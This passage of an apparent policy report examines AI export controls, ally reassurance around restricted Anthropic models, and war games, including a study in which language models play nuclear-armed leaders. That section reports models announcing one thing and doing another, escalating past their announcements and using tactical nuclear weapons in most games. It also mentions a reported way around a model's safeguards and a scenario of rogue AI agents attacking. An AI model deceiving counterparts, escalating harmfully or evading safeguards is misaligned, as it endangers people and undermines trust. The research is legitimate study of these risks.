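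The rule on rented computing may be a better test. If it cuts off capacity abroad and Chinese models fall further behind over the next year or two, the leaks mattered as much as Anthropic says. If Huawei's output rises well above the forecasts, substitution is faster than Anthropic believes. Researchers would still have to separate the rule's effect from the effects of American measures against distillation, which began at about the same time, and of whatever the Chinese government decides to do with the chips in Hong Kong.

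### China's controls on minerals

China has also used export controls against the United States. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned the export of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These materials are used in semiconductors, satellites and weapons. According to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), China restricted exports of seven rare earth elements in April 2025, during the tariff dispute, and broadened those controls in October.

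Withholding minerals raises the cost of American chips and weapons, so it could dissuade the United States from building some of them. China's more immediate aim was to deter new chip controls and compel the United States to drop old ones. Its position is strong because it produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

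The pressure seems to have worked in 2025. The Straits Times reports that the mineral controls helped force Washington to back down in that year's trade war. Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea at the end of October, and China suspended most of its restrictions for a year, though it kept a ban on sales to American military users. The United States suspended a rule that would have extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms. Trump's offer of the H200 followed within weeks, though he also had other reasons for making it, including months of lobbying by Nvidia.

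China's leverage did not prevent the November 2026 rule. The Commerce Department issued it days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, when the suspension of the mineral ban was about to expire. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse, as The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia’s Jensen Huang comeback doesn’t end ‘malicious’ risks from US* noted, but on 24 November it extended the suspension for two months.

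Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China needed to stop American controls from escalating, but would destroy the truce if it reimposed its own on rare earths. The threat to reimpose them was most useful while China did not carry it out. Carrying it out would also speed up American efforts to find other suppliers, much as the American chip controls gave China more reason to support Huawei.

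The United States kept adding pressure. It blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on 23 November, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount*. By 1 December the Treasury had also imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, according to the Chinese ministry's complaint in Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. These may be the sanctions Bessent threatened in July over distillation. The trade truce and China's pause on rare earth controls were both due to end on 10 January 2027, and China's pause on the mineral ban was due to end on 27 January.

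## Whether allies have been reassured

The rules that kept American chips out of China also determined how many chips America's allies could buy. In June 2026 the United States went further and cut its allies off, without warning, from two of the best AI models. Both policies matter for assurance because an ally that trusts its protector has little reason to pay for its own substitute.

### What an ally fears

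Political scientists describe two fears that pull an ally in opposite directions. One is abandonment, in which, for example, a hostile state uses AI to shut down the ally's power grid and the United States decides that a confrontation isn't worth it. The other is entrapment, in which the alliance draws a country into somebody else's war. Hosting American computing power may make a country a target, as the Gulf states found when Iran struck Amazon's data centres.

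AI also makes allies fear losing access to the technology. Few countries can make frontier models or the chips that run them, and an ally whose banks and hospitals come to depend on American models could lose access to those models if Washington ordered it.

Nuclear guarantees rarely required allies to have their own nuclear weapons. The United States protected Japan and West Germany by promising to use its weapons on their behalf. The American bombs in Europe stay in American custody. When South Korea grew nervous about North Korea's arsenal, the United States gave it a voice in nuclear planning through a Nuclear Consultative Group, set up in 2023, but did not give it weapons. Some allies doubted the American promise anyway. Charles de Gaulle asked President Kennedy in 1961 whether he would trade New York for Paris, and France built its own arsenal.

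A promise to retaliate could cover AI-enabled attacks in the same way, but defence against them usually requires using the technology. If an American company uses a model to find flaws in a popular browser and then repairs them, German users benefit as much as American ones. But the company won't check software that a German hospital wrote for itself, so the hospital or its government needs access to the model. An ally also uses that access every day and notices at once if it is cut off, whereas a nuclear guarantee can go untested for decades.

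### How Washington ranked its friends

Before any of these policies took effect, *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) sorted the American debate into three camps. Supporters of control would share the best AI only with a small club of close allies, supporters of diffusion would sell it widely before China could offer an alternative, and supporters of leverage would trade it for concessions. The club it describes would include Britain, Japan and the Netherlands but exclude India, the Gulf states and Türkiye, which is a NATO member.

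The Biden administration came close to the first approach in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025. Eighteen allies and partners, including Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost freely, while countries under an American arms embargo could buy practically none. Most other countries were each limited to 790 million units of processing performance through 2027, about 50,000 H100s, though some companies could qualify to exceed the limit. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, including some weights produced abroad.

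The ranking put 12 of America's 31 NATO allies in the top group. The other 19 included Poland and the three Baltic states, which border Russia and depend heavily on American protection. The administration had practical reasons for its choices, such as the risk that smugglers would move chips on to China. But a Polish official could fairly conclude that the United States did not trust Poland with a large data centre, even though it was willing to fight for the country.

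Most of the rule never applied. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the bulk of it, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Allies and chip companies had protested against it. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. Allies then went 18 months without knowing what would replace it. The government formally removed the rule on 19 November 2026, when it also dropped the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

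The replacement also ranks countries, though less openly. Its licence requirement for Singapore, Thailand and three other countries exempts buyers with headquarters in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Bangkok more easily than a Thai company can, even though Thailand is an American treaty ally. WilmerHale notes that the bureau may add more countries to the list.

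### What Washington offered instead

The Trump administration wanted allies to buy American AI. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, proposed selling complete packages of chips, models, software and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". An order issued the same day gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the export programme. Groups of companies would propose packages, and the government would help finance and promote them. The plan also said allies should copy American export controls and not sell China what American companies could not. It suggested imposing tariffs on allies that refused and extending American rules to their products.

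GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* had argued for such a policy earlier in the year, recommending financing for data centres abroad and trade agreements that would encourage reliance on American suppliers. For Washington, this reliance keeps Chinese companies out. An ally may welcome the chips but still worry about the reliance, which would increase the harm from a later cut-off.

The biggest early deals went to countries with no American defence treaty. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) describes an agreement with the United Arab Emirates for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The diffusion rule's ordinary quota would have allowed the Emirates roughly a tenth of that number over three years. Saudi Arabia's deal with the United States included more than $80 billion of investment between the two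 countries. The security terms were still under negotiation when CNAS wrote.

The Gulf states had money and electricity, and they could turn to China. Winter-Levy reports that Saudi Arabia, after facing limits on American chips, expanded its joint ventures with Chinese companies and invested $400 million in Zhipu. He also warns that a host government could steal model weights from a data centre on its soil, or seize the building if it thought a breakthrough was near. If turning to China helped the Gulf states get better terms from Washington, other partners may do the same, even though the policy was meant to bind them to the United States.

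Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is closer to an alliance. Its members declare that they will cooperate to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips to data centres. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia were early signatories. But the declaration is not binding and does not promise members access to any model or chip. Singapore was subject to the November licensing rule despite signing.

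National AI institutes also test models together. The American and British institutes agreed to cooperate in April 2024 and later examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. An international network of institutes formed that November, with members including Japan, South Korea, Canada and the EU. An ally that takes part learns about upcoming models and can warn its own companies. This gives it something like South Korea's seat in the nuclear consultations, but testing a model for a few weeks does not give the ally a right to keep using it.

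### Who could use Mythos

The best test of these arrangements came with Anthropic's Mythos models, which the company held back because of their hacking ability. The main changes in access took less than three months:

| Date (2026) | What changed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview went to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations | Anthropic |
| Around 1 June | Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Anthropic |
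| 12 June | Foreign nationals lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and then everyone did | Commerce Department, then Anthropic |
| 26 June | About 100 organisations regained Mythos 5 | Commerce Department |
| 30 June to 1 July | The controls ended and Fable 5 returned worldwide | Commerce Department, then Anthropic |

In April most of Europe was left out of testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports a Politico survey of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model, and it had not been able to test it. The agency's head, Claudia Plattner, said that the possible arrival of such tools on the open market raised questions of national and European security. Britain was much better placed, since UK AISI had tested the model and the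 government said it had already acted on the results.

Anthropic made this division without an order from any government. It chose the members of Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders early access, which had grown to about 200 organisations by June. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he was interested in making Mythos available to governments allied with the United States. An ally that wants this kind of protection has to let a foreign company see its weak points, and the EU's negotiations were slow partly because the two sides had to settle how far Anthropic could see into European systems while the model worked on them.

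The American government then barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, to the public days earlier. It could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

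The government was worried that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find too. The company wanted its product back, and its account of the government's evidence is hard to check because Commerce did not publish the letter.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds the legal reasoning unusual. The department treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, despite its earlier advice on cloud services. The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the order to all foreigners worldwide. An American customer with employees in Canada was among the first to sue.

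Britain's prime minister's office asked for an exception and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Britain had signed Pax Silica six months earlier, and UK AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its release. Days after the order, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) repeated someone else's report that the administration would refuse the other G7 countries too. Human Events is partisan, but the answer Britain received is consistent with the report.

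Accounts differ on what ENISA lost. The Next Web lists it among the bodies that had gained access, while Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* says the agency was invited and then learned it could no longer accept. Mediafax quotes ENISA as saying in early June that the terms were still open, so it probably lost an offer of access rather than a tool it was already using.

Some users kept access to the older Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, names two, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, both American. Techzine notes that the order did not explicitly mention the Preview. It is therefore unclear whether the government required ENISA's exclusion from that version or Anthropic chose it out of caution.

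The government restored access at home first. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that around 100 organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June. Anthropic described them as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The controls ended four days later, but the Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic was still working with the government on when its international partners could have Mythos 5. Allies regained the public model when the controls ended, but were still waiting for Mythos 5, which their defenders wanted most.

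The shutdown lasted less than three weeks and probably did little direct damage. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argues that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order did not affect, were good enough for most European uses. The essay also suggests that the government may have wanted to stop Fable for Americans too and used export law because it was available. If so, the order is better evidence that Washington gave little weight to its allies' needs than that it meant to exclude them. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon at the time over the military's use of its models, and nothing the allies had done caused the order or could have prevented it. An ally can keep a conditional promise in force by meeting its conditions, but it cannot protect itself that way from a dispute between an American company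 and the US government.

### What the allies said

European officials complained cautiously. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", Foo and Bayer reported for Reuters. He added that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. Politicians were blunter. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and the nationalist leaders Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders also called for European AI.

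Not everyone in Europe wanted the models back. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, said Europe was better off without them because their safeguards were too weak. AI Frontiers replies that defenders need the best models to find flaws before attackers do. This is a good argument for access to Mythos but a weaker one for unrestricted sales of Fable.

Security specialists objected to the order but kept working together. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 senior American and allied experts signed an open letter against the restrictions within a week. It also reports that trust between the two sides' cyber defenders stayed strong after years of joint operations. This suggests that officials who deal with each other every week can remain reassured even while politicians become less so.

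Polls measure attitudes to the alliance as a whole more than attitudes to AI. In a November 2025 survey by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, only 16 per cent of respondents in the EU called the United States an ally. The survey preceded the Fable order by seven months, so the order cannot have caused this distrust. A security guarantee also does not necessarily remove a public's wish for its own weapons. A December 2021 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 71 per cent of South Koreans wanted their country to build nuclear weapons.

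### Hedging or industrial policy

Governments also build AI for jobs, tax revenue and prestige, so a national model does not by itself show distrust. In February 2025, 16 months before the Fable order, the EU announced its plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. In August 2025 South Korea chose five teams to build national models, and that October Nvidia announced it would supply the country with more than 260,000 chips. A programme that runs on American chips might protect South Korea if an American company withdrew a model, but it would give little protection against an American ban on chips.

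The cost of a substitute for American AI is a better guide to an ally's motive for adopting it. Suppose that losing American AI would cost an ally 1,000, and that a national model would prevent half the damage for 40 a year. If the ally sees a 2 per cent chance of a cut-off each year, the model saves it an average of 10 a year and isn't worth building. If an incident raises that estimate to 10 per cent, the average saving is 50 and the model is worth building. An ally that starts paying for an expensive substitute after such an incident has therefore probably lost some trust. Adopting a cheap one is much weaker evidence of lost trust. If a free Chinese model would prevent a fifth of the damage and cost 2 a year to keep ready, it would save an average of 4 a year even at a 2 per cent risk, so even a fairly trusting ally should have one.

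Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, so a Chinese one is in this narrow sense a more dependable backup than an American model that customers reach over the internet. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 did. But AI Frontiers says that businesses often choose Chinese models because they are cheap and good enough, and those businesses would do so even if they trusted Washington completely.

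The clearest European moves away from American suppliers involve older software. According to the German Marshall Fund, France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision, and its German counterpart also changed supplier. This looks like hedging, because intelligence agencies have an obvious security motive and changing such a system is expensive and disruptive. But it is probably not a response to the Fable order, since an agency is unlikely to choose and announce a replacement within days.

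Europe's actions on AI have been weaker than its words. AI Frontiers notes that the EU had scaled back plans for very large data centres and repeatedly delayed its law on cloud computing and AI. The Commission's July 2026 plan on cybersecurity and AI aims partly for secure access to advanced systems, which would include American ones. The Decoder reports that European experts disagreed about what to do next and that the continent lacked large data centres and the power plants to run them.

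This inaction may reflect Europe's lack of means to replace American AI rather than continued trust in the United States. Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, yet AI Frontiers judges that Meta's models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. France built nuclear weapons in the 1960s and could keep them for decades, but a country that built a frontier model would have to build another within months to keep up.

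### Promises that depend on companies

Unlike American nuclear weapons, the AI models that allies want belong to companies, and the United States government can forbid a company to serve an ally far more easily than it can compel one to. Anthropic had already refused to relax its limits on certain military uses of its models for the Pentagon, so an American promise to share a model in a crisis might also depend on whether the developer approved of the use. Either the government or the company could also withdraw its permission later.

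In late June, OpenAI limited three GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had asked for the limit. OpenAI said it did not want such reviews to become permanent. An executive order earlier that month had proposed that developers voluntarily give the American government up to 30 days with some new models before other trusted partners received them. Under this proposal, allies would start looking for flaws up to a month after the United States did.

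Allies have some power because the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply other essential parts of the chip industry. AI Frontiers suggests that Europe should also build data centres for American developers, which are so short of computing power that Anthropic agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, $1.25 billion a month for access to more. A developer that depended on European sites would have a reason to resist an order to cut Europe off, but it might still have to obey, as Anthropic did within hours. An ally that hosted more of America's computing power would also have more sites that an enemy might want to bomb.

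## What war games, surveys and simulations show

Researchers can rarely tell from real events why a government held back, or whether an ally would have acted differently if it had felt safer. They can study such questions by inventing a crisis and asking officials, members of the public or language models to respond to it. In the best designs, they change one fact for half the participants and compare the results. But participants don't face the real consequences of their choices, such as losing a city or an election.

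### War games with autonomous weapons

RAND organised an early game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players fought a conventional conflict with AI and autonomous weapons, and used the weapons' settings to signal resolve. A weapon that fires on its own makes a threat easier to believe, since its owner cannot back down at the last moment. But the speed of these systems also led to unintended escalation. RAND concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting the signals deterrence depends on, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

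RAND also found that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) suggests a reason. Players in his games escalated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft, so an attacker has less to fear from hitting a drone. Neither result concerns the language models that governments worry about now. A single exploratory game like RAND's can also show only that accidental escalation is possible, not how likely it is.

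In early 2023 CSIS tested whether it matters how much a government knows about its rival's AI. Its paper *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players advised a fictional nuclear power whose ally had a territorial dispute with another nuclear power. The organisers split them at random into two groups, gave one an estimate of how far the rival had built AI into its armed forces and government, and told the other only that the rival had such AI. Everything else was the same, including the rival's moves, which the organisers had scripted to escalate the crisis.

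In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The groups did not differ significantly in the overall severity of their choices, but the players who knew less preferred middling responses that would test the rival. These made up 60 per cent of their choices, against 36 per cent in the other group. They chose the mildest responses 4 times, and the other group did so 10 times. By the third round, the rival had struck both countries with conventional weapons. The players who knew less hit back significantly harder than the other group, though without nuclear weapons. Some argued for escalating to de-escalate. The two groups rated the risk of nuclear war about the same.

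The study is too small to support CSIS's interpretation that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. If not knowing a rival's AI capabilities really raised the share of players who chose a harsh response from 40 to 60 per cent, a study with about 15 players in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. The third-round result could also be due to chance. CSIS compared the groups in about six ways, and six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one false difference about a quarter of the time. The players in each group also discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive person could have influenced the whole group.

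The result is still plausible. It fits Arnold's worry that states will struggle to tell how advanced their rivals are, and the players said they wanted both sides to understand each other's AI better. But the rival had AI in both versions of the game, so the comparison measures only the effect of knowledge of AI, not the effect of AI itself.

### Crises over AI development

RAND has since run a much larger series of exercises on AGI. Rich Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, and more than 1,400 player-hours. At two hours a session, that is about 13 to 14 players per session. The players usually act as the president's senior advisers and have to recommend a response.

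*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the scenario closest to the argument over MAIM. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies report that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says that its own system has reached AGI and asks the government for help. The players could recommend countering the Chinese programme, speeding up the American one or seeking an understanding with China.

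The players' recommendations depended mainly on two beliefs. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage took options that could destabilise relations with China more seriously, and wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures to act in time. Players who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an entente with China. The players also realised that they could not easily check China's 12-month timetable or the company's announcement, and wanted the government to be able to do so quickly.

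This matches the formal models, in which a bigger prize makes reckless behaviour more attractive and fear of losing control makes restraint easier. But Predd and colleagues did not assign these beliefs at random. A player who already distrusted China might have been more likely both to believe in a lasting advantage and to recommend tough measures, so changing that belief might not have changed the recommendation. The exercise also covered only the American side, so players could recommend an entente without learning whether China would accept it, or sabotage without learning how China would respond.

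Other exercises in the series concern threats with no obvious government to deter. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), Shenk, Chessen and colleagues ran ten sessions on a biological threat with 119 participants. They then propose capabilities that include better disease surveillance, early warning and counterintelligence. These would help blunt an attack, which is closer to denial than to punishment.

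*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes separate exercises in which senior officials in three American allies, Germany, the Netherlands and France, played cabinet ministers during an AI crisis. Each of the three sessions had 15 to 20 participants, who found that they depended on what the AI's developer chose to tell them. European governments had the same problem when they tried to get access to Mythos. The exercises show what allied officials would need in such a crisis, but not whether an American promise would have reassured them.

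### Whether people believe an automated threat

Survey experiments can include many more people than a war game, and researchers can vary a threat by a few words. For *Out of the Loop Again*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) surveyed British members of parliament and two samples of the British public about a Russian invasion of Estonia. Respondents found a nuclear threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, if an automated system would carry it out. The explanation is the same as for the weapon settings in RAND's game.

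Lonergan (2025) points out in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that if a state delegates its retaliation to an AI and cannot call it off, or if its rival merely suspects this, the rival has less reason to believe that holding back will keep it safe. In the earlier formula, where deterrence holds if (*c* − *e*)*H* > *B*, automation can raise both *c* and *e*. With the original numbers (*H* = 100, *B* = 40, *c* = 0.6, *e* = 0.1), the left side is 50. If automation raises *c* to 0.8 but fear of a malfunction raises *e* to 0.45, the left side drops to 35, which is below *B*, and deterrence fails even though the rival finds the threat more credible.

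A survey will miss this effect if it asks only whether people believe a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz also asked about backing down, which is a better measure. But respondents who say they would back down do not actually lose territory, and a real parliament might react to an automated threat by arming itself or by striking the system that controls the missiles. Lonergan's essay is an argument rather than an experiment, and she calls for researchers to test such propositions, including the claim that deterring particular uses of military AI should be easier than deterring its development, where red lines are hard to draw.

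Deterrence depends as much on the willingness to retaliate as on the ability. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Kreps and Schneider asked Americans about attacks that had similar effects but were carried out by different means. Respondents were less willing to use force in response to a cyberattack. If their leaders feel the same way, a state that expects punishment for bombing a power station may expect much less for shutting it down with an AI-assisted intrusion. But leaders also have classified intelligence, advisers and allies to consider, so their decisions may differ from the public's first reaction.

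### Language models in nuclear crises

Language models can play hundreds of turns of a war game without the fatigue and time limits of human players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

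Each turn, both players chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale that the models could not see, with nuclear signalling at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, threats of strategic nuclear strikes at 850 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. Each player also announced what it would do, not necessarily truthfully. Sometimes the program randomly replaced an action with a more extreme one, and only the player whose action was replaced learned that this was an accident.

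Payne measured credibility by comparing announcements with actions and by having each model rate its opponent every turn. The ratings covered whether the opponent's signals matched its recent actions and whether it followed through on its threats and stated aims. The table gives the share of ratings in which opponents called a model highly credible.

| Model | Signals match actions | Follows through |
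|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 26% |

The ratings are beliefs and could be wrong. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. In the middle range of the scale, from 200 to 500, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents could see this in the record of earlier turns but did not adapt.

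At least in games without a deadline, opposing models predicted that GPT-5.2 would neither attack nor retaliate hard. Both *e* and *c* in the deterrence formula were therefore low, and because the gap between them was small, its rivals could escalate safely. GPT-5.2 lost all four of the games without a deadline that it played against other models.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It won six of eight, and the median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900. In one game it mostly held back for 18 turns, then launched an expanded nuclear campaign, which the program's accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had just cited GPT-5.2's habit of not following through. A rival's past restraint was therefore a poor guide to its behavior as time ran out. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not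 explain the whole change. If it explains most of it, that is a problem for MAIM, because a rival on the verge of superintelligence would impose this kind of deadline.

### Whether believed threats embolden

After 268 nuclear-level actions, including threats and strikes, the other side de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time, and 18 per cent once a player had reached the level of tactical nuclear use. Judging whether the threats had any effect also requires the rate of de-escalation after non-nuclear moves. If that rate were only 10 per cent, for example, the nuclear threats would have worked rather well.

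Payne goes further and argues that believed threats can embolden. His main evidence comes from the games in which a model played itself:

| Players | Credibility of both | First nuclear step | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini and Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

Each Claude player treated the other's threats as credible, but both escalated quickly until one won. Payne calls this a credibility trap. Each player expected the other to press on and treated retreat as a defeat that every rival would notice. One reasoned that if it gave way, the whole world would learn that pressure worked.

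The two GPT-5.2 players were just as credible, but neither used a nuclear weapon. They began nuclear signalling on turn 6 and never went beyond it in 40 turns. The timing of nuclear use in the Claude game is less certain. Payne says it began on turn 4, but one player, in its reasoning on turn 5, still described both sides as signalling just before it chose an expanded nuclear campaign, so actual use may have begun a turn later.

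These three games cannot show that credibility speeds up conflict. The pair with low credibility took its first nuclear step soonest, and the two pairs with high credibility behaved in opposite ways. Each pair also played only one game, each in a different scenario. The Claude players were a rising power and a declining one, and the prompt warned the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. The GPT-5.2 players faced a test of an alliance. The games support a narrower point, which Payne also makes, that the effect of credibility depends on what others believe a player is committed to.

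The rules also favored escalation. The player that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Their own tendencies partly explain this, but it may also be because the game gave concessions little reward.

### Why models are poor stand-ins for governments

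Payne counted tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several serious crises. Payne suggests that this record may be partly luck and that the taboo could break under enough pressure, but a simulation that produces nuclear use in nearly every crisis is still a bad guide to how often governments would use nuclear weapons.

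The difference probably has several causes. Kennedy and Khrushchev were frightened in 1962, whereas a model has no family to lose in a nuclear war. Models are also trained on a great deal of Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Their behaviour depends on developers' choices too. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training made GPT-5.2 less likely to escalate, and a change in that training could alter the result without any change in international politics. In these games, a single model also played an entire government, with no generals to object or legislature to persuade.

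Payne cites a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Their behaviour also depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario, but hardly changed with the kind of opponent.

Payne thinks that language models can help to explore crises only if researchers first check them against human behaviour, and he does not propose that they make nuclear decisions. His tournament is better evidence about the models, which matters because officials already use AI for analysis, as the episode of the Chinese ship illustrates. An official who finds a model cautious in a leisurely exercise might get very different advice from it an hour before a deadline. But all three models in the tournament were out of date by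 late 2026, and their successors may behave differently.

### What senior officials told OpenAI

Interviews come closer to the people who would make the decisions. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) spoke to senior figures in American national security for *AI and International Security*, which OpenAI published in February. The paper does not state how many people they interviewed or what they asked, but it thanks 18 people for speaking with them. The 18 include H. R. McMaster and Jon Finer, who held senior posts under Trump and Biden respectively, the directors of RAND and the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, and OpenAI's own chief economist.

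None of the interviewees claimed they could predict how AI would change international security. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Many interviewees thought the decisive question was how well armed forces would absorb the technology. They also worried that AI would leave less time for decisions and make war seem to require little sacrifice.

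Pruet and colleagues argue, much as Powell does, that a state has more reason to attack a rival's AI if progress is sudden than if it is gradual. Nobody knows which to expect, and they think this uncertainty may have produced a "period of false stability" in which governments put off costly decisions.

All four work for OpenAI, which sells AI to governments and has an interest in being close to the officials who regulate it. Their conclusion that governments need more technical information from AI companies may well be right, but acting on it would also give OpenAI a larger role. They chose quotations from an unspecified set of conversations, so readers cannot tell how many interviewees held a given view. They also interviewed no Chinese officials, so their paper cannot show whether Beijing would believe an American threat.

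### Where the designs agree

The most consistent finding across the human games and the interviews is that ignorance of a rival's AI is dangerous. CSIS's players acted more forcefully when they knew less, RAND's wanted a way to check claims about AGI before acting on them, and OpenAI's interviewees considered uncertainty the central problem. These findings favour inspections and other ways for rivals to show each other their AI capabilities. But better information might not always help, since Tan's model suggests that proof of a rival's imminent success could cause panic.

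Time pressure and high stakes also pushed both RAND's players and Payne's models toward aggressive choices. A government may therefore make its own threats less likely to work by telling its rival that the race for superintelligence will end soon and that the winner will take everything.

When they believed a threat, British respondents were more willing to back down, while Payne's models usually escalated. The human result deserves more weight because governments consist of people, but the respondents answered only once, while the models faced the consequences of their choices over many turns. CSIS's players fall between the two because they were people who played several rounds. They looked for diplomatic ways out in the first round, but by the third, after the rival had attacked, they all believed they were at war.

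These studies draw on a small and mostly American group of people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. RAND ran several of the games, and both its president and Horowitz, whose survey found automated threats more credible, spoke to OpenAI. Chinese officials playing the same scenarios might reach quite different conclusions about which threats to believe.

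## Whether the three goals can be pursued together

A government cannot choose who hears its threats, so if an American official threatens China's AI laboratories, governments in Tokyo, Berlin and New Delhi will also hear the threat and draw their own conclusions. The three goals also depend on the same few assets, chiefly a lead in AI, the means to punish, and control over who can use the best models, so using one of these assets for one goal can easily set back another goal.

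### Threats that weaken the promise to spare

In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), the political scientist Reid Pauly explains that a threat is hard to combine with the promise Schelling thought it needs, because steps that make the threat more believable can make the promise less believable. He calls this the assurance dilemma, although a promise to a rival is a form of reassurance.

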